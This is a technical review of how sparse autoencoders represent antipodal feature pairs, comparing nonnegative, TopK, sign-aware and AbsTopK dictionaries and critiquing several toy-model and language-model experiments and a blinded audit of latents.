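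With a small penalty, the best bias is at the median of s. In the running example the median is 0, so the best solution has two latents. If the second feature were on alone in more than half of inputs, the median would be −1, and the code with values 0, 1 and 2 would be best.

In more dimensions, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. An optimal code then needs one latent for each ray from this point to the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports a test on points that form a cross in the plane, which is what two perpendicular antipodal pairs produce if only one feature is on at a time. Only four of the dictionary's 30 latents ever became active, one for each arm of the cross.

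All of this depends on the penalty, which a TopK SAE doesn't have. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. For a single pair with k = 1, the biased latent stays within the limit of one active latent, so its loss is as low as that of the two-latent code. When the layer has other features, a latent that is almost always on takes up one of the k places that could otherwise go to another feature.

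### One latent per feature or one per axis

Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs on antipodal pairs they had constructed. In their geometric test, Protocol C, they placed eight pairs in a plane, and the two features in a pair were never active together. They compared a nonnegative SAE with 16 latents, two per pair, and a sign-aware SAE with eight. A sign-aware latent can be negative, so one atom can represent both directions along an axis.

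The nonnegative SAE learned one direction per feature, and the sign-aware SAE learned one per axis. The evidence is a plot of the learned directions on the unit circle, where they lie near, but not exactly on, the true directions. Wieciech and colleagues don't count the matches in this plot. They also show the activations of one sign-aware latent, which have a large peak at zero and a lobe on each side. Each SAE had exactly as many latents as its expected solution needs, so the test shows that each can learn its expected solution, but not that it would do so with a larger dictionary.

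The same protocol includes a harder test in which 16 pairs share the plane and several can be active at once. A pair counts as consolidated if one latent has an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with its axis and follows the pair's sign on both sides. Across 16 seeds, the sign-aware SAE with one latent per pair consolidated fewer than 5% of pairs when two or more were active together. The correlation between the best latent and the pair's signed value was still about 0.55, so some signed information survived. Wieciech and colleagues therefore limit their claim about one latent per pair to inputs with a single active pair.

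Crowding probably explains much of this failure. Sixteen axes in a plane are on average 11° apart. When two features at right angles both have value 1, their sum is a vector of length 1.41 halfway between them. A single atom in that direction would reconstruct the sum with a smaller total coefficient than the two true atoms. The cosine cut-off is also loose for a plane this crowded, because it accepts errors of up to 26°.

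Protocol A avoids the crowding by placing 128 axes in random directions in 512 dimensions. Each axis is active on 5% of inputs. When active, its value is positive 70% of the time and negative otherwise, and the positive values tend to be larger in magnitude. The nonnegative models here are gated SAEs, which use separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly, so the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the active values.

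Wieciech and colleagues computed a slope for each side of an axis. The slope is the factor that best rescales the SAE's estimates to the true values, so 1 is ideal. The table gives averages over 16 seeds.

| SAE | Latents | Slope, positive side | Slope, negative side | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.0130 |
| Gated | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.0100 |
| Sign-aware | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.0100 |

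With one latent per axis, the gated SAE's estimates were almost useless on the negative side. They were also too large or too noisy on the positive side, as the slope of 0.59 indicates. Doubling the number of latents fixed the estimates on both sides.

The errors fit the same explanation. Noise in the data, with a variance of 0.01 per dimension, accounts for nearly all the error of the two better models. The narrow gated SAE has an extra error of 0.0030. Given the stated frequencies and magnitudes, the negative values contribute 0.0033 to the average squared activation per dimension, so this extra error is about what the narrow SAE would have if it ignored the negative values.

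### Atoms that match a feature but never fire

For the nonnegative SAEs in Protocol A, Wieciech and colleagues looked for the best atom on each side of an axis separately. Bal says it is more common to match each feature to the atom with the largest absolute cosine and count the feature as recovered if that cosine is high enough. Bal tested whether atoms matched this way respond to their features.

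The experiment uses a toy autoencoder that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is on with probability 0.05 and, when on, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The trained model stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the model's activations. With k = 4, all 22 stored features matched an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, compared with 18 in a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13.

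For each match, Bal presented 500 inputs that contained only the matched feature and recorded how often the atom fired. In a second test, Bal set the atom to zero and measured the change in the toy model's output for that feature. The ablation specificity is this change divided by the average change in the other outputs. In the SAE with k = 4, 20 of the 22 matched atoms fired for their features and two never did.

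| Feature | Matched atom | Cosine | Fires when the feature is alone | Ablation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | positive | 100% | 535 |
| 8 | 78 | −0.9997 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 22 | positive | 100% | 347 |
| 5 | 22 | −0.9998 | 0% | 0 |

Features 1 and 8 form an antipodal pair, and so do features 0 and 5. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one atom for each shared axis, and that better training would not help because a ReLU passes only one side.

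The matching rule could produce the same table even if the SAE had learned two atoms per axis. Every atom has the same absolute cosine with two features whose directions are exactly opposite, so the rule assigns both features the same atom, however many atoms lie on the axis. An atom without the unusual bias described above fires for only one of the two features, so the other always appears to have a silent match.

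The directions in the toy model are not quite exact opposites, but the difference is small enough for the same thing to happen. Suppose the SAE had learned two atoms with these made-up cosines:

| | Atom A | Atom B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9999 | −0.9985 |
| Feature 8 | −0.9997 | 0.9990 |

Atom A has the larger absolute cosine with both features, so the rule matches both to A. The audit would report a silent match for feature 8, even though atom B points in that feature's direction and could fire whenever the feature is present.

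Bal reports only the best match for each feature, which doesn't rule out a second, positively aligned atom. Another result suggests that the SAE can learn such atoms. Features 2 and 4 are also an antipodal pair in the toy model. In the SAE with k = 13, both matched the same atom, which didn't fire for one of them. In the SAE with k = 4, each matched an atom that fired for it. These were most likely two atoms with opposite directions, the standard two-latent solution.

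The reconstruction error is a weaker check. If the SAE failed to reconstruct a feature whose direction has length about 1, the average squared error would rise by about 0.05 × 1/3, or 0.017. Two missing features would add 0.033. Bal reports an average error of 0.0106 for SAEs with k = 4. The training loss sums over the eight dimensions, and if the reported error does too, it is too small for both features to be missing. If the reported error is an average over dimensions, two missing features would add about 0.004, which is compatible with 0.0106. The reported error also comes from earlier runs, not from the SAE in the table.

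Even a low error wouldn't prove that each feature has its own atom, because several other atoms can combine to reconstruct −u. But a decoder bias can't explain how atom 78 could represent both features, because the atom contributes nothing at any value of feature 8, and a constant bias can't track a value that varies between 0 and 1. Settling whether each feature has its own atom would require the largest signed cosine for features 5 and 8 and a list of the atoms that fire when each is present alone. The audit already computes the activations needed for that list.

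Bal also forced the silent atoms to take negative values on inputs without the feature. This raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs, and the output for feature 5 by 203 times. Bal takes this to mean that an atom can be used to steer a feature even when it can't be used to monitor it. But the encoder can never produce a negative value for these atoms. Forcing a negative value amounts to adding a vector in the feature's direction, which would raise the feature's output whether or not the SAE had a latent for it.

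The sample is also small. Bal counts five antipodal pairs, two in one SAE and three in the other, but both pairs in the first SAE also appear in the second, so only three are distinct. All three come from one toy model, and the audit has one seed per SAE.

### Signed cosines and firing rates

The audit still shows that an atom can have a near-perfect absolute cosine with a feature and never respond to it. In the running example, absolute cosine can't distinguish between the three solutions discussed above. The table gives the measurements for the second feature, assuming independent features and a small threshold. The firing rates are for the atom with the largest signed cosine.

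| What the SAE learned | Largest absolute cosine | Largest signed cosine | Fires when the feature is on | Fires when it is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atoms u and −u | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| atom u, no bias | 1 | −1 | 0% | 10% |
| atom u, bias −u | 1 | −1 | 10% | 100% |

The signed cosine shows whether the SAE has an atom for the second feature. The rate in the first row is 90% instead of 100% because the two features cancel when both are on.

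For the first feature, the signed cosine is 1 in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the biased latent. That latent also fires on every input that contains the first feature. The problem is visible only in its firing rate on inputs without the feature, which is again 90%. An evaluation should therefore report the signed cosine and the firing rates on inputs with and without the feature. It should also match atoms to features by signed cosine, because adding the sign after matching by absolute cosine doesn't recover an atom that wasn't selected.

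The same problem affects audits of real models. Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from example prompts, then used the absolute-cosine rule to match them to atoms in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model. Only seven concepts had a match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the seven matched atoms never fired for its concept. A single atom was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. Absolute matching doesn't show whether the concepts with negative cosines also have positively aligned atoms of their own.

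## Several pairs at once: single features and their combinations

A layer can hold an antipodal pair on each of several perpendicular axes. If the axes line up with the m neurons, the directions are the columns of W = [I, −I], where I is the m × m identity matrix. Feature i has direction eᵢ and its partner has −eᵢ, so m dimensions hold 2m features. If partners never occur together, as is often the case for features that training pairs up, the value sᵢ on axis i determines both features on that axis.

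Decoding is easy if the directions are known. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours stored 120° apart, where every code is unique if at most two colours are active. With antipodal pairs, if the two features in each pair are never active together, two ReLUs per axis recover every value, however many axes are active. Finding the directions is harder, because a sum of features from different axes can look like a single feature.

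### Cross-polytopes and cubes

Let magnitudes range from 0 to 1, and suppose first that only one feature is active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of 2m segments from the origin to eᵢ or −eᵢ. The convex hull of these segments, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them, is the cross-polytope

|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_m| ≤ 1.

With two axes the shape is a square standing on one corner, and with three it is an octahedron. With m axes it has 2m corners, each of which is a single feature at full strength. Elhage and colleagues also describe the octahedron as three antipodal pairs in perpendicular subspaces, with no interference between the pairs.

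If all axes can be active together, each sᵢ ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the others do, and the activations fill a cube. Each of its 2ᵐ corners is a sum of m features, one from each axis. A single feature at full strength now lies at the centre of a face. With two axes, for example,

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1).

The cross-polytope and the cube are both built from the segments that run from −eᵢ to eᵢ. The cross-polytope is the convex hull of their union, and the cube is their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums that take one point from each segment. A corner of the hull of a union is a corner of one of the parts, while a corner of a Minkowski sum is a sum of corners, one from each part. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) uses both facts in a proof about an unrelated problem.

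In intermediate cases, at most k axes are active at once, and the corners are the sums of exactly k features from different axes.

| Axes | Features | Corners, one axis at a time | Corners, up to two axes | Corners, all axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 1,024 |

### What a search for extreme points returns

The cone of an antipodal pair has no extreme rays, but the convex hull of the data has corners if the magnitudes are bounded. A method that looks for these corners finds the features in the first case and combinations of features in the others.

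A few joint activations are enough to change the result, because the hull depends on which inputs occur, not how often. With ten independent axes, unit magnitudes and p = 0.1 for every feature, the activation e₁ + e₂, with all other axes off, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8⁸, or 0.0017, and so does e₁ − e₂. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 17 of each. Their midpoint is e₁, so the first feature is not a corner of the sample's hull, even though it also appears alone about 134 times.

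Some search methods also assume that the hull is a simplex, which has at most m + 1 corners in m dimensions. They depend on "pure" points, which here would be inputs with one feature on. *Semi-supervised Vertex Hunting, with Applications in Network and Text Analysis* (2025) gives an example without pure points, in which all the data lie in a disc inside the true triangle, so the smallest triangle around the disc can have any orientation. With antipodal pairs, the search can fail even when there are many pure points, because those points are not corners and the hull is not a simplex.

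*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that such sums of shapes are common in real networks. It argues that the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, form a Minkowski sum of polytopes, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. An antipodal pair fits this scheme as a polytope with two corners, u and −u.

The same work also tests archetypal analysis, which describes every data point as a weighted average of a few "archetypes" that are averages of data points. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the activations as well as an SAE did. This is evidence that the activations have a compact convex shape, but not that the archetypes are features, because an exact fit to a filled cube with m axes requires an archetype at each of the 2ᵐ corners, and each corner is a combination of features.

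*Into the Rabbit Hull* states that activations from one layer generally don't determine the polytopes in the sum. For example, a regular hexagon is a sum of three segments and also a sum of two triangles. But the paper's claim that simple shapes can be sums of segments in infinitely many different directions is too strong. Every edge of such a sum is parallel to one of the segments, so a filled square allows only the two directions of its sides. Someone who knows that the data are a sum of antipodal pairs can therefore read the axes off the square. Without that knowledge, the axes are ambiguous, because a square is also a cross-polytope whose axes are the square's diagonals.

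### Two axes and their diagonals

With two axes, unit magnitudes and exclusive partners, each axis is active with probability 2p. If the axes are independent, the patterns have these frequencies:

| Active axes | Activations | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 64% | 0% |
| one | (±1, 0), (0, ±1) | 32% | 0% |
| both | (±1, ±1) | 4% | 100% |

At p = 0.5 only the four corners occur. The opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on one diagonal, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so the data also fit a description with two antipodal pairs on axes rotated by 45°:

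d₊ = (1, 1)/√2 and d₋ = (1, −1)/√2.

In this description exactly one feature is active on each input, with magnitude √2, whereas the original description has two active features, each with magnitude 1. Both use four features and reconstruct every input exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer the original axes. The sparsity penalty is lower for the diagonals, because their coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2.

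PCA can't distinguish the two descriptions, since the variance is the same in every direction. ICA can, because s₁ and s₂ are independent, while the two values on the diagonals are dependent, since exactly one of them is nonzero at a time. The excess kurtosis is −2 along the original axes and −1 along the diagonals, so a search for the projection furthest from Gaussian returns the original axes, with each pair merged. Selecting for sparsity instead would return the diagonals.

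Limiting the number of active latents doesn't determine the orientation either. A TopK SAE with four latents and k = 1 can reconstruct the corners only with atoms along the diagonals. With k = 2 it can use two antipodal pairs at any angle, because two perpendicular coordinates describe any point in the plane. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when their sparsity level is wrong. In its toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the cosines between atoms were lowest when k was near the true number of active features. That diagnostic would not help here, since atoms along the original axes have the same cosines as atoms along the diagonals.

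### The composed-features experiment

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment on nearly this case. Each input contained one x feature (x₁ or x₂) and one y feature (y₁ or y₂), and the four combinations were equally likely. Magnitudes were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The two active features had the same magnitude in the correlated version and independent magnitudes in the uncorrelated version.

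Anders and colleagues first trained a toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions. It stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions on one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. This surprised them because each feature was on in half of the inputs and so wasn't sparse, but two features that are never on together can share an axis without being sparse.

Anders and colleagues then trained ReLU SAEs on the hidden activations, with five learning rates and five strengths of the L1 penalty. With correlated magnitudes, the SAEs mostly learned directions away from the original axes, such as one for x₂ and y₁ together. At the setting the researchers show in detail, only one of five SAEs found any original feature. With uncorrelated magnitudes, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly at nearly every setting. A few found the original features when the learning rate was high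 and the penalty low, but other runs at the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss.

The two versions put the activations in different places. Correlated magnitudes give a cross along the diagonals, so the SAE never receives an activation along an original axis. Uncorrelated magnitudes fill the whole square. An axis-aligned code then has an average penalty of E|s₁| + E|s₂| = 1. The diagonal code has a penalty of

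(|s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|)/√2 = √2 · max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

which averages √2 × 2/3, or 0.94. The diagonals are therefore 6% cheaper with uncorrelated magnitudes and 29% cheaper with correlated ones. This accounts for the combinations in both versions, but not for the cleaner result in the version with the smaller saving. Demian Till, whose earlier post had raised the worry about combinations, suggested in a comment that many of the SAEs had failed to reach the optimum of their own objective.

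Anders and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the cosines between atoms. Penalizing the signed cosines had no effect, because rotating all four atoms together leaves every cosine unchanged. Penalizing the absolute cosines produced either the same solution or one in which two atoms collapsed onto each other, because the penalty is no higher for a duplicate than for an antipodal partner.

### The objection about the basis

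One commenter objected that the SAE's training data contained no information about the basis the experimenters had chosen. On this view, four antipodal directions at any angle would count as a success. Another commenter argued that the diagonals were the natural axes of both datasets because they need smaller activations. Anders agreed that the "true" features of the first dataset were not the ones he had intended.

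The objection is correct for the correlated version, in which all the data lie on the diagonals, but too strong for the uncorrelated version. There, the sides of the filled square are parallel to the original axes, and s₁ and s₂ are independent, so ICA could find those axes. The second commenter also called the diagonals the principal components, but the variance is the same in every direction in both datasets. The argument from smaller activations holds without that claim.

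Anders replied that a different basis would still be a problem in language models. If an SAE has separate latents for the word "the" in three different contexts, it isn't obvious how to recover a feature for "the" itself. In the toy model, by contrast, adding two neighbouring diagonals recovers an original direction.

### When the original axes cost less

The SAE's penalty favours the original axes if features appear alone often enough. With unit magnitudes and independent axes, let a = 2p be the probability that an axis is active. The average penalties are

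- 2a for the original axes
- √2 · a(2 − a) for the diagonals, which cost √2 whether one axis is active or both.

The original axes give a lower expected L1 norm than the diagonals when a is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which means p is below 0.29. At p = 0.1, the expected norm is 0.40 on the original axes and 0.51 on the diagonals.

Variation in magnitude can have the same effect, but only if it is independent between the axes. Let M be the size of the value on an axis, including the zeros, with mean μ. The original axes cost 2μ, and the diagonals cost √2 times the average of the larger of two independent draws of M. That average is μ(1 + G), where G is the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. The original axes are therefore cheaper when

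G > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

| Values on each axis | G | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|
| always active, magnitude 1 | 0 | diagonals |
| always active, uniform magnitude | 0.33 | diagonals |
| always active, exponential magnitude | 0.50 | original axes |
| active on 20% of inputs, magnitude 1 | 0.80 | original axes |
| active on 20% of inputs, uniform magnitude | 0.87 | original axes |

Uniform magnitudes vary too little to restore the axes by themselves, which matches the experiment, but they raise the limit on activity from 59% of inputs to 88%. If the two magnitudes are always equal, as in the correlated version, the larger never exceeds the smaller, so the diagonals still give a lower objective value than the axes, however widely the shared magnitude varies.

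Anders and colleagues also tested data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs then found the original features, but not reliably, and there was no robust trend across settings. With uncorrelated magnitudes, the average L1 penalty on these data is 0.63 for the original axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the SAEs that still learned combinations had probably stopped at a worse solution. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the L1 penalty itself favours combinations when single features are this common.

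*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* approaches the question through a condition that every optimal code must satisfy. For data in which each feature sometimes appears alone and some inputs have no features, the paper gives a simple sufficient test. For a given latent, each other latent contributes its average value divided by its value when alone, multiplied by one minus the cosine between the two atoms. These contributions must add up to at most 1. With m antipodal pairs of unit magnitude, the partner contributes 2p and each of the other 2m − 2 features contributes p, so the test is

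2mp ≤ 1.

A code with one latent per feature passes if inputs have at most one active feature on average. For two pairs, that means p ≤ 0.25, which is slightly stricter than the limit of 0.29 derived from the penalties.

A code can satisfy the full condition without being optimal. At p = 0.5 no feature appears alone, so the simple test doesn't apply. The original axes still satisfy the full condition, even though the diagonals have a lower penalty. Rotating the four atoms from the original axes by a small angle θ lowers the penalty from 2 to 2 cos θ, but the slope at θ = 0 is zero, and the condition only rules out codes where some small change lowers the penalty with a nonzero slope.

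So far, the SAE has had four latents for four features. With more latents, combinations can lower the penalty again because, as the same paper points out, one atom aligned with an input always has a lower penalty than two atoms that add up to it. At p = 0.1, a dictionary with eight atoms, four for single features and four for the corners, has an average penalty of 0.38 instead of 0.40. The original features keep their latents, but a combination latent fires in their place on the 4% of inputs where both axes are active.

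Two pairs are also an unusual case, as Anders and colleagues point out, because there are as many combinations as features. With three pairs there are eight combinations but only six features, so six latents can't cover every combination. A partial mixture can still have a lower penalty than the original features. If all three pairs are always active with magnitude 1, the penalty is 3 for the original axes, and replacing two of them with their diagonals lowers it to 2.41.

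## Two features or one signed variable

The calculations so far started with known features and derived the activations from them. A researcher studying a trained network has only the activations. An axis with values on both sides of zero may represent either two features or a single signed variable.

### Why the activations can't decide

As in a nonnegative code, any number s splits into a positive part, s₊ = ReLU(s), and a negative part, s₋ = ReLU(−s), of which at most one is above zero. A signed variable with direction u therefore contributes

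su = s₊u + s₋(−u),

which is also what two mutually exclusive features with directions u and −u contribute. The translation works in reverse too, because any two exclusive features f₁ and f₂ are the positive and negative parts of f₁ − f₂. The two descriptions give the same activation vector on every input, so the distribution of activations is identical under both.

Other features in the layer don't help decide between the two descriptions. Suppose a "whiskers" feature is on only when the cat feature is on. In the signed description, it is on only when s is positive. Any other correlation or cluster in h can be restated the same way.

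Whether a method finds two features or one signed variable depends on an assumption built into it. A ReLU SAE has to use two latents to represent both directions of an axis, while an SAE with signed latents can use one. The squared latents of bilinear autoencoders rely on a third assumption, that the size of a projection is enough to detect a concept, whatever its sign. Dooms and colleagues call this energy separability.

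### What asymmetry adds

In the running example, the two sides of the axis are mirror images. Real axes are rarely so symmetric, but differences between the sides don't necessarily mean that there are two separate features.

Suppose the features are exclusive and have magnitude 1, but the first is on for 10% of inputs and the second for only 2%. Then s has mean 0.08 and variance 0.1136, and its third central moment is

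0.08 − 3(0.08)(0.12) + 2(0.08)³ = 0.0522.

Dividing by the cubed standard deviation gives a skewness of about 1.36. Requiring positive skewness therefore determines the sign of the axis and puts the more common feature on the positive side. This rule cannot determine the sign in the symmetric case.

The skewness is not enough to determine how many features there are. A central bank's rate decisions are one signed variable, and they could have the same distribution, with a rise at 10% of meetings, a cut at 2% and no change at the rest. A single ordinary feature that is on for about 22% of inputs also has a skewness of 1.36. Skewness also can't always orient an asymmetric axis. It would be zero if the rarer feature had a magnitude of about 1.52 instead of 1, because the larger values would offset the rarity.

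A single signed variable can have different magnitudes on its positive and negative sides, so unequal magnitudes suggest two features with different scales but don't prove it. Pressure relative to the atmosphere, for example, can rise many atmospheres above zero but can't fall more than one below. In the synthetic data that Wieciech and colleagues used to test calibration, each axis carried one signed coefficient by construction, yet its positive values followed a log-normal distribution with mean 1.13 and its negative values an exponential distribution with mean 0.67.

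Separate clusters at −1, 0 and 1 are only weak evidence for two on-or-off features, because one signed variable can produce them too, such as a vote where −1 means against, 0 means abstention and 1 means in favour. The absence of clusters is equally weak evidence for one signed variable, because two features whose magnitudes vary continuously from zero leave no gap between "off" and "on".

Different thresholds suggest that each side has its own detector. For instance, a latent might respond above 0.2 on the positive side and only below −0.6 on the negative side. A signed variable whose neutral point is −0.2 instead of 0 would do the same with one threshold of 0.4, since

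s + 0.2 > 0.4 when s > 0.2, and s + 0.2 < −0.4 when s < −0.6.

Wieciech and colleagues prove this equivalence for their sign-aware latents. Any pair of thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ is equivalent to one symmetric threshold, (δ⁺ + δ⁻)/2, and a shift in the latent's bias.

### The case for one signed latent

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that many concepts naturally have two directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. An SAE with nonnegative latents must either split such a concept into two features or lose one side of it.

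Their argument starts from sparse coding. They take one step of the proximal gradient method, a standard optimisation method, from a code of zeros. This step is a linear map followed by a function that depends on the sparsity penalty, so it has the form of an SAE encoder. An L1 penalty with nonnegative coefficients gives a ReLU with a threshold. A limit of k nonzero coefficients, also nonnegative, gives TopK. Sparsity does not require the nonnegativity constraint in either case.

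AbsTopK keeps TopK's limit of k active entries but drops the non-negativity constraint. It selects the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. With k = 2 and encoder outputs of 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and −0.2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −1.4. If each feature is a signed variable, TopK has discarded the strongest signal because of its sign.

On four language models, Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE and a third, JumpReLU, which passes values above a threshold unchanged. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error. Some advantage is expected whatever the axes represent, because every nonnegative code is also a permitted signed code. With the same number of atoms and the same k, the best signed dictionary therefore can't have a higher reconstruction error than the best nonnegative one.

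They also compared the methods on six tasks at eight model layers. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and trailed another method in seven. It scored best at all eight layers on two of the tasks, which measure how selectively a researcher can remove one concept by deleting latents. Wieciech and colleagues did not use those two measures because a 2026 audit had raised doubts about their reliability.

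AbsTopK also did well at steering. At layer 18 of the model Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. But steering adds or subtracts a direction, which a researcher can do with any SAE's atoms, and Zhu and colleagues describe setting ordinary nonnegative latents to negative values. The results therefore show that AbsTopK learned useful directions, but they don't show that each direction carries one variable.

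Their most direct example is a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This fits a signed gender variable, but it would also fit two separate features like cat and car, because replacing "cat" with "car" in a sentence turns one feature off and the other on, which changes the sign of s.

### The case for two latents

The argument for splitting is that a single latent for an antipodal pair can have two unrelated meanings. In the toy models, features became partners because they rarely occurred together, regardless of meaning. If cat and car shared a latent, someone who labelled it from its strongest positive activations would call it "cat" and overlook the car. With separate latents, a researcher can label, monitor or remove each feature alone.

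Merging unrelated features costs a signed SAE nothing if their directions are exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues calculate the cost for two equally weighted, exclusive features whose directions have cosine c, where c is zero or negative. The best single direction leaves a fraction

(1 + c)/2

of their squared length unexplained. That is half for perpendicular features, a quarter at c = −0.5 and zero at c = −1. The objective therefore favours packing opposite features into one latent, and it does so equally for a genuine signed variable and for two features that have nothing to do with each other.

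A researcher can in principle undo either mistake. If one signed latent merges two features, applying one ReLU to the latent and another to its negation separates them. If two latents split one signed variable, subtracting one from the other recovers it. In practice, a researcher who hasn't noticed the mistake will miss the second meaning of the merged latent or the connection between the split ones.

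### The half-width comparison

In their language-model tests, Wieciech and colleagues compared signed and nonnegative latents on the same activations. They took these activations halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B at three sites: the output of an MLP (a block of neurons), the output of an attention layer, and the residual stream (the running sum to which both add their results).

If a fraction p of features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents as a nonnegative one. Wieciech and colleagues tested the extreme case, p = 1, by comparing a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents to a nonnegative gated SAE with 32,768. They also trained a gated SAE with 16,384 latents to separate the effects of sign and width. The table gives the sign-aware SAE's score minus the gated SAE's, averaged over three seeds, with about 64 latents active per token. Dead latents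 are those that don't fire.

| Site | R², gated SAE twice as wide | R², gated SAE of equal width | Dead latents, gated SAE twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | −73.5 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | −34.9 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −54.3 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | −82.0 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | −62.2 points |
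| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | −41.3 points |

The sign-aware SAE roughly matched a gated SAE of twice its width, but the extra width was mostly unused. At Pythia-1B's MLP output, 73.7% of the wide gated SAE's latents were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 live, about as many as in the narrower gated SAE. Nearly all of the sign-aware SAE's 16,384 latents were live, almost twice as many as in the wide gated SAE.

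The comparison therefore shows that sign-aware training makes good use of a small dictionary. It doesn't test one latent per axis against two. It also can't show whether two opposite features are related in meaning, because an exactly opposite pair of unrelated features saves a latent just as a signed variable does.

Wieciech and colleagues also counted the latents that fire often enough on both sides to calibrate each side. At Pythia-1B's MLP output, 28% of the sign-aware latents did, compared with all of the latents in an AbsTopK SAE of the same width. In SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the shares were 8% and 100%. Both methods used the same activations and a similar number of active latents, so the proportion of two-sided latents depends heavily on the method and can't serve as a count of the signed variables in a model.

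### Separate gains for each sign

A sign-aware latent multiplies the projection of h on its atom by a learned gain, which can differ between the positive and negative sides. When Wieciech and colleagues forced the two gains to be equal at Pythia-1B's MLP output, R² changed by only 0.0015, although separate gains might seem necessary if the sides were two features with different scales. They recommend a simpler latent with one gain and one threshold, which had an R² of 0.7193 in a later test at half width, slightly above the 0.7169 for the version with separate gains and thresholds.

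The result is useful for designing SAEs but doesn't help determine the number of features. The gain converts a projection into a coefficient. For an atom of length 1, the right conversion factor is 1 on both sides, whatever the features' magnitudes, because the projection already includes any difference in magnitude. This is confirmed by the synthetic data with log-normal positive values and exponential negative values, where equal gains gave a reconstruction error of 0.009964 instead of 0.009963.

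### The blinded audit

Whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings depends on the inputs that activate each side. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 sign-aware latents that fire on both sides, 25 from each site. For each side, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. Two language models judged each pair of sets without seeing labels or activation strengths. They described each set, then classified the relation between the two.

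A verdict counted only if both judges agreed, which they did for 135 latents. They found coherent opposition in two of these (1.5%) and judged the two sides unrelated in 64%.

The controls make these figures easier to interpret:

- Sides taken from two different latents at random were unrelated in 65% of cases and never opposed.
- The two sides of AbsTopK latents were unrelated in 59%.
- Pairs of gated latents with nearly opposite atoms were unrelated in 63%.

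By this measure, the two sides of a signed latent had no more in common than two sides picked at random. One of the rare exceptions was a latent in Pythia-1B's residual stream that separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

The judges were imperfect. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation only 75% of the time. Both judges found the two sides at least partly interpretable in just 36% of the latents, but two oppositions would still be only about 4% of those latents. The judges could recognise an obvious opposition, since both correctly identified all four clear-cut ones that Wieciech and colleagues had planted.

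The audit counts against the claim that signed latents usually recover concepts such as positive and negative sentiment. The gated pairs also count against the fragmentation argument, because if nonnegative SAEs often split nameable axes in two, some of those fragments should have appeared among the pairs with nearly opposite atoms. But the sample had only 30 such pairs, so it could easily have missed a few axes like gender.

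The audit examined the latents of an SAE, so it does not show that the models themselves store unrelated features in exact opposition. An SAE may pack features into one latent to save space even if their directions are only roughly opposite. A latent with two unrelated sides could reflect the SAE's limited width, or it could follow a real variable in the model that people have no name for.

Wieciech and colleagues also published examples that they selected without blinding. One latent in Pythia-1B activates positively on passages about education-reform groups and negatively on passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. They present it as a motivating case of opposed evidence on one direction, but these could just as well be two political topics that rarely appear in the same sentence. Because either reading is easy to justify, the blinded figures deserve more trust than these examples.

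### The interventions

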